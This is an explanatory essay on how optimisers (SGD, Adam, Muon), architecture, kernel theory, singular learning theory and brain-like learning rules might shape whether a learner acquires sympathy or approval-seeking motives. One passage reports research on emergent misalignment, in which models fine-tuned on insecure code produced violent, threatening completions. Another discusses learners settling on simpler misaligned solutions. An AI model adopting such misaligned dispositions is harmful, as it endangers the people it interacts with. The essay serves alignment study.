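The learner that started with *s* = 8 and *p* = 0 kept that gap under plain gradient descent. If each step also shrinks both weights by 1%, the gap falls from 8 to about 2.9 after 100 steps and to 0.05 after 500. A motive left over from earlier training could fade this way even if the later data never contradicted it.

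### The flat-minimum debate

An older argument also uses gradient noise to explain why SGD generalises well. A **flat minimum** is a low-loss setting of the weights where small changes hardly raise the loss, while at a **sharp minimum** they raise it quickly. As Pascanu and colleagues recount, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber argued that noise stops the weights from settling into sharp minima. They also argued that flat minima should generalise better, because weights that tolerate error take less information to describe. Optimisers such as SAM apply this idea by seeking out flat minima to improve generalisation.

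The network with weights *u* and *v* shows both the appeal of the argument and its main weakness. At a perfect solution, the curvature in the steepest direction is 2(*u*² + *v*²), which is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1). Gradient descent is stable near a minimum only if the curvature is below 2/η. For a learning rate η of 0.1, that limit is 20, so gradient descent can settle at (1, 1) but not at (10, 0.1).

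But *uv* is 1 in both settings, so they compute the same function. One is fifty times sharper, yet it generalises exactly as well. Many real networks can be rescaled in the same way. In a network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and block negative ones, we can multiply all the weights into a unit by ten and divide the weights out of it by ten without changing any output. Sharpness measured this way therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled, even though this rescaling doesn't change the network's behaviour.

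In *Generalization at the Edge of Stability*, Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) review the evidence and conclude that flatness is neither necessary nor sufficient for good generalisation. They also point out that modern training often doesn't settle at a single minimum. When the learning rate η is large, the greatest curvature tends to stay around or above 2/η while the loss keeps falling, and the weights move around within a bounded set. They prove a bound on generalisation error that depends on the geometry of this whole set, using all the curvatures instead of only the largest.

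Flatness is even less informative about motivations. Most of the debate is about accuracy on new data from the same source. Vasudeva and colleagues cite evidence that flatness may not predict performance on data from other sources, or that flatter solutions may perform worse on it. In the network for sympathy and approval, every perfect solution has the same curvature, so a bias towards flat minima could not favour either motive. If a brain-style learning rule settles in sharper minima than gradient descent, that alone does not show that it learns different motives.

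### Which features an optimiser learns first

An optimiser also has a geometry, a way of measuring the size of a step. Sign descent measures a step by its largest change to any single weight, so it can change every weight by that amount without making the step bigger. Muon measures a step by its effect on a whole matrix of weights.

Suppose the gradient for a two-by-two matrix has the rows (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5). We can break it into two patterns. The first has strength 4, and in it both inputs rise together. The second has strength 1, and in it one rises as the other falls. These strengths are the gradient's singular values.

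| Optimiser | Rows of the update | Movement along the strong pattern | Movement along the weak pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (2.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 2.5) | 4 | 1 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) and (1, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |

Muon sets all the non-zero singular values to 1, though in practice it uses a fast approximation that only brings them close to 1. The network in the first example had only one output and therefore only one pattern, so Muon would have reached the same weights as gradient descent.

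*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) analyses the effect of this over a whole training run. In a simple two-layer network, gradient descent learns patterns one at a time, strongest first, and each takes a time proportional to 1/strength. Simplified Muon learns them all at the same speed and finishes the weakest first, in a time proportional to the square root of the strength. If one pattern is four times as strong as another, the weaker one takes four times as long to learn as the stronger one with gradient descent, but half as long with simplified Muon.

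Gradient descent tends to start with a few dominant patterns, which researchers call a **simplicity bias**. This bias can make a network rely on the wrong cue. Vasudeva and colleagues trained small networks to tell handwritten zeros from ones and twos, with a red patch on every zero and a green patch on the rest. They then swapped the colours. Networks trained with Adam still got 86% right, compared with 66.6% for SGD.

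In another of their experiments, each image had a car or a truck in the lower half and a digit in the upper half. The vehicle always matched the correct label, and the digit matched it 95% of the time. On the hardest group of test images, networks trained with Adam scored 14.2% and those trained with SGD scored 0.8%. Vasudeva and colleagues then retrained only the last layer, using balanced examples, and the scores rose to 84.7% and 71.0%. So even the SGD networks had learned a good deal about telling cars from trucks, but their outputs barely depended on it. Similarly, a learner could recognise distress well and still act only on approval.

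Simplicity bias can also help. Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, in a different position for each digit, so that either the pixel or the handwriting was enough to identify it. On test images where the two disagreed, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. When the researchers made the pixel brighter in training, Muon became better than SGD at identifying digits from handwriting alone, because SGD concentrates on whichever feature is stronger while Muon learns both.

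If motives form in the same way, neither optimiser favours kindness in general. Gradient descent should lean towards the motive tied to the dominant training signal, which is approval-seeking when approval dominates and sympathy when distress does. Muon should leave more room for the other motive.

The optimiser can also affect how a model extends a rule to new cases. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. The model never saw steps of −2 in training. When trained with SGD, it handled them nearly as well as steps of 2. When trained with Muon, it handled them poorly, apparently because it had learned the different steps more separately. Developers already use Muon to train much larger models, such as DeepSeek-V4, but nobody knows whether the same weakness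 matters in them.

Muon's more even learning should help most with rare cases, such as the few examples of rescues nobody is watching, which could distinguish sympathy from approval-seeking. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, tested this with a task in which three different rules determined the right answer in 60%, 30% and 10% of examples. Muon beat SGD with momentum by only about one percentage point overall, but on the rarest rule it scored 67.6%, against 55.6% for SGD and 56.0% for Adam.

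The researchers then repeated the training, keeping the irrelevant background inputs but freezing the weights from them at their random starting values. Scores on the rarest rule rose to 84.4% for Muon, 84.9% for SGD and 88.6% for Adam. Muon's earlier lead had therefore depended on what those weights were free to learn. In a different task with many irrelevant inputs, all twenty optimiser settings scored about 50% on the hardest cases, no better than guessing. Freezing the weights from those inputs raised the scores of the three main optimisers to between 68% and 71%, a larger improvement than any choice of optimiser had produced.

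### Equal scores, different functions

Several of these comparisons involve networks that also differ in test accuracy. A stricter test of underspecification checks whether optimisers that reach the same accuracy learn different functions. Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *Same Error, Different Function*, using forecasts of how much the share prices of large American companies would fluctuate the next day. They trained each combination of four architectures and three optimisers (SGD, Adam and Muon) 13 times and compared predictions on 564,795 held-out observations. Most combinations had nearly the same average error.

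To rule out luck, Cortesi and colleagues retrained the networks from the same three sets of starting weights, with the data in the same order for every optimiser. In 11 of 12 comparisons, networks trained with different optimisers made predictions that were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with either optimiser alone. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. These differences would matter to an investor, because portfolios chosen using the forecasts varied by up to 58% in the amount of trading, even though their risk-adjusted returns before costs were similar.

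The exception was the transformer, for which switching between Adam and Muon made no more difference than rerunning one of them. Since language models are mostly transformers, the effect may not carry over to them. Share prices are also very noisy, and simple linear formulas forecast them about as well as the networks did. Data with so little signal constrain what a network learns less than most language tasks would, so the choice of optimiser can matter more.

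A comparison can also mislead if one run has got further in training than another. In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) address this by comparing runs at the same training loss instead of after the same number of passes through the data. At equal loss, changing how strongly Adam rescaled each weight's step still clearly affected how updates were shared among the weights. Most of the learning rate's effect disappeared, which suggests that the learning rate mainly changes how far training gets.

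The optimiser also affects how much a network retains of earlier tasks when it learns a new one. Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three versions of a digit-recognition task in turn, each with the pixels shuffled differently. They compared SGD and AdamW with Shampoo, an optimiser that takes account of how changing one weight affects the slope for others. They ran ten trials, starting all three optimisers from the same weights in each. The networks trained with Shampoo retained the earlier versions best. In a second test, the network learned digits two at a time. With Adam, it was accurate only on the last pair by the end, while with Shampoo it kept some accuracy on earlier pairs.

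Pascanu and colleagues present these tests as closer to thought experiments than to a proven method. Still, forgetting matters for motives because developers train AI systems in stages. An optimiser that reduces forgetting might preserve motives learned early, whether kind or bad, through later training.

### From features to motives

Few experiments change only the optimiser and then measure a goal, a preference or a character trait. Most comparisons of optimisers measure speed or accuracy. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), for example, compares Muon with AdamW in language-model agents with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, on long tasks where rewards are rare. In one comparison at the largest size, the agent trained with Muon learned earlier, but the agent trained with a well-tuned AdamW matched its overall performance across training. Performance measurements cannot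 show whether the two agents had the same goals.

The closest evidence on character comes from changing how fast and how long a model trains. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) studied emergent misalignment by training GPT-4o and 12 open models to write insecure code, then asking them to complete neutral sentences unrelated to code. One sentence began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. A model trained on secure code wrote about ending the friendship, while a copy trained on insecure code wrote about threatening the person with a gun.

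Only two of the 12 open models consistently became misaligned, and both had more than 200 billion weights. The misalignment usually appeared after the model had mostly learned the coding task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping training early could have kept at least 90% of the coding skill without significant misalignment. The researchers could not save intermediate versions of GPT-4o, so they cut its learning rate to 3% of the usual value. This removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

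An optimiser setting can change a model's apparent character while barely affecting how well it learns the task. This is probably because the setting changes how far training goes, not because one optimiser tends to produce a different motive. The result is also hard to reconcile with *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, which found no strong examples of learning schedules that produced models that fitted the task as well and behaved better elsewhere. The findings may differ partly because the standards do, since Schreiber and Goldstein accept a small loss of skill.

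The optimiser could also affect motives more directly. For the learner that was already sympathetic when an approving crowd first appeared, a rewarded rescue raised *p* by only 0.0018 under plain gradient descent. Sign descent discards the size of the gradient, so with a step of 0.05 it would raise *p* by 0.05. After 40 rewarded rescues, *p* would be 2, and the learner would perform the same act 88% of the time for approval alone, with nobody in distress. Under plain gradient descent, *p* would be about 0.07, and the learner would do so 52% of the time, up from 50% at the start.

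Adam should behave somewhat like sign descent here, because it scales up gradients that have been small for a while. If so, the order of a learner's experiences would matter less under Adam than under SGD. But large networks use the same weights for many cues, so the effect could be much weaker in them.

Researchers could test this in Brown and Young's mazes by training agents on the same sequences of goals with SGD, Adam and Muon, starting from the same weights, and comparing their choices between objects once they were equally skilled. They would need many seeds, because Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents acquired different preferences when only the seed changed. Differences between optimisers would have to be larger than the variation between seeds, which is the standard Cortesi and colleagues applied to share prices. A similar test on language models could use the conflicts Højmark and colleagues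 devised between a grader's wishes and a user's.

Even a clear result might not be due to the optimiser alone. *Optimizer-Induced Spectral Scaling Laws* reports that switching optimisers had a larger effect than some architectural changes on how effectively transformers used extra width. Pascanu and colleagues consider the objection that an optimiser's bias can often be built into the network instead. Their example is a method that favours sparse networks, in which most weights are close to zero. One can get this effect either by rewriting each weight as a power of another number, which changes the network, or by multiplying each weight's step by a power of the weight's size, which changes only the optimiser.

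The second version hardly changes small weights and never changes a weight of exactly zero. For the learner with *s* = 8 and *p* = 0, it would raise *s* to 10 and leave *p* at zero, the same result as an architecture with no connection from approval.

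## What the architecture contributes

Removing the connection from approval was easy because the two-weight network had a separate input for approval, *a*. Real networks receive pixels or words, and no single connection carries approval. Their architecture still affects what they learn, because it determines how a weight change made for one situation affects the network's behaviour in others.

### How one lesson spreads

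A network uses the same weights for many inputs, so a training step that changes its answer to one input usually changes its answers to others. The **neural tangent kernel** measures this spread. For an input *x*, let ∇*f*(*x*) be the gradient of the network's output, which lists one slope for each weight. The kernel of two inputs is the inner product of their lists, which means that we multiply matching entries and add up the results:

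K(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*) · ∇*f*(*x*′)

In the two-weight network the output is *s* × *d* + *p* × *a*, so its slopes with respect to *s* and *p* are *d* and *a*. The kernel of a watched rescue (1, 1) with itself is 2, and its kernel with the empty street (1, 0) is 1. Every step that raises effort in the watched rescue therefore raises effort in the empty street by half as much, so the learner that started from zero ended with an effort of 10 in the watched rescue and 5 in the empty street.

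Now suppose approval reaches the network through a fixed connection of strength 0.1, so that the output is *s* × *d* + 0.1 × *p* × *a*. The kernel becomes *dd*′ + 0.01*aa*′. A watched rescue has a kernel of 1.01 with itself and 1 with the empty street, so the same training now produces an effort of 9.9 in the empty street. This network can still represent pure approval-seeking, with *s* at 0 and *p* at 100, but gradient descent starting from zero doesn't reach those values.

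With more varied data, we can split the network's error into patterns that shrink independently of each other. These patterns are the kernel's **eigenfunctions**, and each has an **eigenvalue** that sets its speed. If *d* and *a* are each +1 or −1 at random, the eigenfunctions of the altered network are simply *d* and *a*, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. For a squared-error loss, small steps and a kernel that stays constant,

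error left along an eigenfunction = starting error × exp(−rate × eigenvalue × time)

When rate × time reaches 10, about 0.005% of the error along *d* remains, compared with about 90% of the error along *a*. The network would need to train a hundred times as long to learn about approval equally well. If developers stopped training here, the network would behave almost as if approval made no difference, whatever the data showed.

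Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced this analysis in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide layers, a network's kernel takes a fixed form at the start of training and keeps it throughout. That form depends only on the network's depth, its units' non-linear function and the spread of its random starting weights. The kernel's eigenfunctions also depend on the inputs the network receives, but not on the correct answers for those inputs.

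For a simple network with one evenly spread input, the top eigenfunctions resemble slow waves, and faster waves have smaller eigenvalues. The network therefore learns broad trends before fine detail, which researchers call **spectral bias**. Other architectures have different kernels. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in an image, so what it learns about a cat in one corner carries over to cats in the other corners. A network with separate weights for every pixel doesn't have this link built in.

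### When the data reshape the bias

Real networks have layers of finite width, and their kernels change as they learn. Baratin, George and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* by training a network with six layers of 256 units to tell whether points scattered over a square lay inside a central disc. After some training, the disc's circular boundary appeared in the kernel's top eigenfunctions. The kernel's eigenvalues also became more uneven, with the twentieth falling from 1.5% of the largest at the start to 0.2% after 2,000 steps.

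The network had therefore become quicker to learn functions containing that circle. A bias that began in the architecture now partly reflected the training labels and would affect whatever the network learned next.

Baratin and colleagues found the same kind of change in larger networks trained on photographs. In one network, the top 40 of 1,000 eigenvalues grew to make up more than 70% of the total. The researchers also mixed 10,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits with 1,000 that had random labels. The kernel aligned with the ordinary examples sooner and more closely, so the regular patterns in the data changed the kernel most.

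This may matter a great deal for motives, because developers train language models on human writing before they reward them for anything. Quintin Pope suspects that this early training makes meaningful behaviours easier to learn than they would be for an untrained network. If so, the architecture's original bias is a poor guide to which motive a reward would strengthen, and the writing is a better one. Pope also notes that researchers have removed the frequency bias from some networks without harming their performance on certain tasks, and wonders whether enough data would eliminate such differences.

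### A price on complexity

The kernel describes how fast a network learns each pattern, while singular learning theory describes which solutions a Bayesian learner would end up with. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, and Elliott and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning. A Bayesian learner starts with some belief in every possible setting of the weights and adjusts each belief according to how well that setting predicts the data, rather than following a path through the weights. A group of similar settings can end up with most of the belief because they predict well, or because there are so many of them.

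The **learning coefficient**, λ, measures a solution's effective complexity. The volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest is roughly proportional to ε^λ, so the smaller λ is, the more slowly this volume shrinks as ε falls. When the two-weight network is trained only on watched rescues, its perfect solutions form a line. The nearly perfect ones form a strip around that line with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. Adding unwatched rescues leaves only one perfect solution. The nearly perfect ones then fill a small ellipse with an area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. Making ε a hundred times smaller removes 90% of the strip and 99% of the ellipse.

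In classical statistics λ is always half the number of weights. In a neural network it is often smaller, because many different settings of the weights compute the same function (Levine, 2026, *Math for AI safety*). A network is simpler in this theory if its λ is smaller, so a network with more weights can be simpler than one with fewer.

With *n* training examples, the learner favours the solution with the lowest **free energy**, which is approximately

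*n* × loss + λ × log *n*

using the natural logarithm. Suppose a simple solution has λ = 5 and a complex one has λ = 10, but the simple solution's loss is higher by 0.0001.

| Training examples | Penalty for the simple solution's extra loss | Penalty for the complex solution's extra λ | Favoured solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 57.6 | Simple |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 69.1 | Complex |

The preference switches at about 670,000 examples and is strong on either side of that point, since each unit of free energy changes the odds by a factor of about 2.7.

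Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, apply this to AI alignment by considering a case where the simple solution is misaligned and the complex one is what the developers intended. Even if the intended solution is the best possible one for the data, a learner with too few examples may learn the simpler, misaligned one. They think such mistakes are likely because human values involve many contingent rules and edge cases that a simpler solution could ignore.

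But the kind motive may be the simpler one, since approval-seeking requires some model of the audience and sympathy doesn't. More data also help only if the two solutions differ in loss, and sympathy and approval-seeking have the same loss when every rescue has an approving crowd. In the two-weight network, every point on the line also has the same λ, so the theory favours neither motive.

All of this describes Bayesian learning and applies to SGD only by analogy. SGD follows one path from one starting point and may never get near the solution with the lowest free energy. Elliott and colleagues note that researchers have verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models, but its link to the stages seen in SGD training is still conjecture. *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials* (2026), which studies a noisy relative of gradient descent, adds that a separate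 theory would be needed for networks with non-analytic activations, such as the widely used ReLU.

Some evidence supports the analogy between SGD and Bayesian learning. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Liam Carroll and others in which small transformers learned to fit lines to examples in their input. SGD first approached a general solution, then moved to one that memorised the training tasks and had a higher estimated λ. A Bayesian learner would switch solutions in the same order as data accumulated. In *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, Mingard (2025) finds that SGD approximates Bayesian inference in wide networks, but that the approximation breaks down when networks learn new internal features. Learning a motive probably involves such features, so the approximation may not hold for motives.

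### What is simple for a transformer

Much of the recent evidence on simplicity bias comes from Boolean functions, which turn a string of zeros and ones into a yes or no. One measure of their complexity is **sensitivity**, the number of digits that would each change the answer if flipped alone. Parity, which gives a yes when the number of ones is even, is as sensitive as possible because every flip changes the answer. Majority, which gives a yes when most digits are ones, is sensitive only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal.

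Before any training, networks are more likely to compute simple Boolean functions than complex ones. Mingard gives an upper limit on the chance that random starting weights compute a particular function, which falls exponentially with the function's complexity. In ordinary networks, ten extra bits of complexity lower the limit about a thousandfold. Increasing the spread of the starting weights weakens this bias. If this halves the exponent, ten extra bits lower the limit only 32-fold. Networks with too little of this bias generalise poorly.

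*Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers favour simple functions more than LSTMs do. LSTMs are an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running memory. The review also describes the choice of activation function, the non-linear step inside each unit, as essential to producing this bias towards simplicity.

*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can prevent a transformer from learning a function. Some settings of the weights compute parity, but for long enough inputs they occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of all settings, and random starting weights almost surely fall outside it. In experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training, although transformers reliably learned majority.

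The proof also covers a function that reports the first digit, which looks simpler than majority to a person. Flipping the first digit changes the answer for every string, and no other flip does. The function's average sensitivity is therefore only one, but no string has a sensitivity of zero, whereas a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with many zero-sensitivity strings. The theorem shows that our sense of what is simple is a poor guide to what is simple for a transformer, so we should be cautious about calling any motive simple. It concerns very long inputs and an idealised transformer, so it doesn't mean that language models can't respond to a single word.

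When training data is noisy, a preference for simplicity can lead to systematic mistakes. *Trapped by simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether networks would learn the true rule when the labels were correct but some of the input digits were randomly flipped. When the rule was the majority of 5 particular digits out of 20, a typical transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs, even at modest noise levels.

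Transformers usually failed to learn randomly chosen rules. They came close to the best possible score on noisy test data but did worse on clean data, because the rule that predicts best from noisy inputs is often simpler than the true one. Peters and colleagues also built a task with a wrong solution that scored about as well as the right one on noisy data. Transformers learned the wrong solution, but no longer did so when the researchers added a loss term that penalised high sensitivity.

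A system learning to be kind would also have noisy inputs, since people hide distress and sometimes fake it. It might learn a cruder rule than the one its developers rewarded, and a test with equally noisy inputs wouldn't reveal this.

These results depend on how one measures simplicity. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) argues that average sensitivity has drawbacks and proposes measuring how little a function's output changes when noise is added to all its inputs at once. The kernel's frequencies and the learning coefficient are two more measures, and the four may not all rank functions in the same order.

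### People and networks on the same task

People also start with simple rules. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 87 people to sort cartoon bees into good and bad. The eight bees covered every combination of long or short wings, two body patterns and two leg counts. A rule based on one feature sorted most of the bees correctly, but not all. People saw each bee 48 times, with feedback. The researchers also trained small networks, with a single hidden layer of 20 units, on the same rules.

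Both people and networks learned the bees that fitted a one-feature rule faster than they learned the exceptions. The researchers also inferred which rule each person was using at each point. The sensitivity of that rule rose over time, as it did for the networks.

Afterwards, people judged bees with one feature hidden. Twenty people had mastered a task in which any of the three features could have served as a first rule. Those who had relied more on a feature early on also relied on it more in this test, so mastering the full rule had not erased the first one. Earlier goals also persisted in Brown and Young's agents.

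This is direct evidence that people and networks share a simplicity bias. But the task has only three features, all equally easy to see, and the researchers didn't test the networks with hidden features. We also can't predict which feature a learner will choose just from a shared preference for one-feature rules.

### Texture and shape

Vision researchers have measured whether people and neural networks rely more on shape or texture to recognise objects. Photographs of cats show both the shape of a cat and the texture of its fur, so a network can learn to recognise cats by either. Robert Geirhos and colleagues separated the two with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an aeroplane covered in elephant skin. The **shape bias** is the share of answers that match the shape, among answers that match either cue.

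*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) reports typical shape-bias scores of 0.96 for adults, 0.90 for four-year-olds and 0.2 to 0.4 for networks. This is a clear example of people and machines generalising differently from data that support classifying objects by either shape or texture. Architecture was an obvious possible cause because convolutional networks use small filters.

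Lu and colleagues closed most of the gap by changing only the training images. Newborns see blurred, low-contrast, washed-out images, and their vision sharpens over years. Lu's team reproduced this development while training ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on 1.5 million photographs. Its shape bias rose from 0.34 to as much as 0.90. A milder version reached 0.70 and recognised 65.0% of objects, compared with 63.0% for the ordinary network.

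The method also substantially raised shape bias in eight other architectures, including transformers. The order of the developmental stages mattered too, since shuffling them produced a weaker shape bias even though the network trained on the same range of image quality. Contrast mattered more than sharpness. A version that scored 0.85 with the full treatment scored 0.73 when only contrast developed and 0.41 when only sharpness did.

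Other researchers doubt that the cue-conflict test measures what it seems to. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test's images spread the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives a network more texture than shape to work with. The human participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

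Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagree about what the textures show. Their agreement was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. The shape-bias score also doesn't measure how well a network uses either cue. A network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

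Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy remained. An older ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy without fine texture, so it didn't rely mainly on texture. It kept only 28% when the researchers cut each image into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys local shape. On the same test, people kept 76% and a ResNet-50 trained with a modern recipe kept 62%. The researchers conclude that the weakness isn't architectural. But some other architectures still depended heavily on local shape, so design may play a part.

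By late 2026 the comparison had become more complicated because many vision systems included a language model. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) cites evidence that these systems have a stronger shape bias than the image-processing networks they contain, and that a written prompt can shift that bias. Users can only prompt the system to select among the features that reach the language model, so they can't recover a cue that was lost in the image-processing network.

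Pope also points to findings that people rely more on shape as they grow up, and that they go by shape for animals but by texture for liquids and pastes. Such a flexible bias would be very hard to build into an architecture, so Pope thinks people must learn it. This case suggests that a difference between human and machine behaviour can come mostly from what each learned from, even when the machine's architecture looks like the obvious cause. But the researchers who closed this gap knew which cue they wanted and could test for it with thousands of images.

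### From simple functions to kind motives

None of these theories can yet rank "cares about people" against "wants approval". Frequency, sensitivity and λ describe a function or the weights that compute it, whereas a motive is a reason for behaviour and can produce many different functions depending on what else the learner knows and wants. Pope observes that a kernel's eigenfunctions are easy to rank by frequency, but much harder to rank by how much learning each one "inclines the network towards liking geese".

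In the two-weight network, the original kernel treats distress and approval identically. Sending approval through a weaker connection cut approval's eigenvalue from 1 to 0.01 without changing what either motive meant. Distress then ranked above approval only because its cue entered the network more strongly. A language model forms its own internal signals for distress and approval during training, and nobody can read their strengths from a plan of its layers. An architecture that used the same machinery to represent the model's own troubles and other people's might favour sympathy, but that would also depend on what the machinery learned.

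Pope suggests studying the kernels of language models that have already trained on human writing. In principle, researchers could write three scenes: a watched rescue, an unwatched rescue, and a crowd applauding help that nobody needs. They could compute the slopes of the model's tendency to help in each scene, and use them to calculate the kernel's value between the watched rescue and each of the other two scenes. In the two-weight network both values are 1. If the value for the unwatched rescue were larger in a language model, a reward for helping in public would initially strengthen helping in private more than helping for show.

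The result would describe only the next small step of training, and it could depend on details of wording. Pope cites research showing that the kernel at a single moment misses effects that build up over many steps. He also reviews evidence that the kernel can still rank tasks by how easily a network learns them, even when it predicts the network's performance badly. The kernel might therefore give a rough ranking of motives.

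Exact predictions are a long way off, even for goals much simpler than human-like motivations. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely a trained network is to go right when the coin is on the left, given the share of training levels in which the coin's position is random. For a linear network, the answer depends on how its inputs encode the scene, not on its random starting weights. For a network with a hidden layer, even one with only two units, Levine listed the question as open in September 2026.

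## How brain-style learning rules assign credit

The multi-layer networks in the previous sections got their gradients from **backpropagation**, the standard method of tracing an error back through a network's layers. Many neuroscientists doubt that a brain could use it. If they are right, a child and a language model could receive the same reward, but their learning rules could credit different connections for it.

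### Backpropagation in a two-layer network

A bear that sees a river expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. The bear should now expect less sound but just as much smell.

A very small network can stand in for the bear. One input neuron represents the sight of the river and connects to a single hidden neuron, which connects to two output neurons, one for sound and one for smell. All three weights are 1, so seeing the river produces predictions of 1 for sound and 1 for smell. The correct outputs are 0 and 1. If the loss is half the sum of the squared errors, backpropagation follows three rules:

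error of an output neuron = correct output − actual output

error of a hidden neuron = slope × sum of (weight to each output × that output's error)

weight change = learning rate × error of the receiving neuron × activity of the sending neuron

The slope is how much the hidden neuron's activity changes when its input rises slightly, which is 1 here. The sound neuron's error is −1 and the smell neuron's is 0, so the hidden neuron's error is −1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the weights from river to hidden neuron and from hidden neuron to sound both fall to 0.8, and the weight from hidden neuron to smell stays at 1. The sound prediction drops to 0.64, as it should, but the smell prediction, which was already right, drops too, to 0.8.

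More examples would repair the damage. Backpropagation is also efficient, as Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*. It computes each neuron's error once and reuses it for every connection into that neuron, so calculating all the gradients takes about as much computation as one forward pass.

### Why a brain might not do this

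Changing the river weight required the hidden neuron's error, which depends on the strengths of the sound and smell connections and on how wrong each output was. A synapse has access to the two neurons it joins, but not to the strengths of synapses further along.

Synapses generally carry signals in one direction, as Etter (2025) notes in *The brain as a blueprint*, so a brain would also need separate connections to carry the error back. Backpropagation requires each of these to have the same strength as the corresponding forward connection, and there is little anatomical evidence for this. However, the strengths may not need to match exactly. A method called feedback alignment sends errors back through fixed random connections, and the forward weights gradually adjust until this random feedback pushes the hidden neurons in a roughly useful direction.

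Real neurons also communicate in spikes, which are all-or-nothing. A slightly stronger input rarely changes whether a neuron fires, so the slope of its output is zero almost everywhere, and it is undefined at the threshold where firing begins. Engineers who train spiking networks substitute a smooth slope in the backward pass. Al Mubasher and Awad (2026) point out in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* that engineers choose the shape of this slope for convenience, not because biology requires it. The survey adds that backpropagation must wait for the forward pass to finish and store every neuron's activity in the meantime, at every time step if the input is a sequence.

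### Hebbian learning

The oldest alternative strengthens a connection when the neurons on both sides of it are active together:

weight change = learning rate × sending activity × receiving activity

Everything in this formula is available at the synapse. But if activities can't be negative, weights can only grow. After the silent river, the bear's sound weight would stay where it was at best. Oja's rule adds a term that makes weights decay:

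weight change = learning rate × (sending activity × receiving activity − receiving activity² × weight)

For a single linear neuron, this keeps the weights bounded and aligns them with the pattern that accounts for most of the variation in the inputs. That pattern may be unrelated to what the animal needs to get right. If cues for distress and approval always appeared together at equal strength, their weights would both settle at about 0.71, whether or not helping did any good.

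Spike-timing-dependent plasticity is a version for spiking neurons. A synapse strengthens if the sending neuron fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving one, and weakens if the order is reversed. The change shrinks roughly exponentially as the time between the two spikes grows. Neither version has a way to adjust a hidden neuron's synapses according to the neuron's contribution to an error several layers later.

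Many classical local learning rules are short polynomials in a connection's weight and the activities of the two neurons it joins. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) uses this to search for new rules. For each layer, its method generates a list of possible terms and learns a coefficient for each.

### Comparing two states

Contrastive Hebbian learning lets a network make mistakes and then correct them. The network first runs freely and makes a prediction, then runs again with the correct outcome present. The rule strengthens connections that were active in the second state and weakens those that were active in the first:

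weight change = learning rate × (product of the two activities with the outcome − product without it)

For the bear's sound connection, the first product is 0, because the sound neuron is silent, and the second is 1, so the weight falls, as it should. The hidden neurons learn too, because connections run both ways and a change at the output spreads back through the network.

Equilibrium propagation is a closely related method that pulls the output only slightly towards the correct answer. It divides the difference between the two products by β, the strength of the pull. Montanari and colleagues present the proof that this gives the exact gradient as β approaches zero. In this limit, the network computes the same gradient as backpropagation without a separate backward pass.

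The method has practical drawbacks. The network must settle twice for each training example, and each synapse must somehow retain the first result until the second arrives. The proof also assumes symmetric connections, so the mirroring problem remains.

### Learning from a delayed signal

None of these rules explains how a synapse could learn from something that happens seconds later. A three-factor rule adds a memory to the synapse, called an **eligibility trace**, and a signal that reaches many synapses at once:

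new trace = decay × old trace + sending activity × receiving activity

weight change = learning rate × broadcast signal × trace

Suppose a trace starts at 1 and keeps 90% of its value at each step, and a reward of 1 arrives ten steps later. By then the trace has shrunk to about 0.35, so with a learning rate of 0.1 the weight rises by about 0.035. A brain could use such traces to strengthen whatever was active shortly before a reward, roughly as shard theorists suggest.

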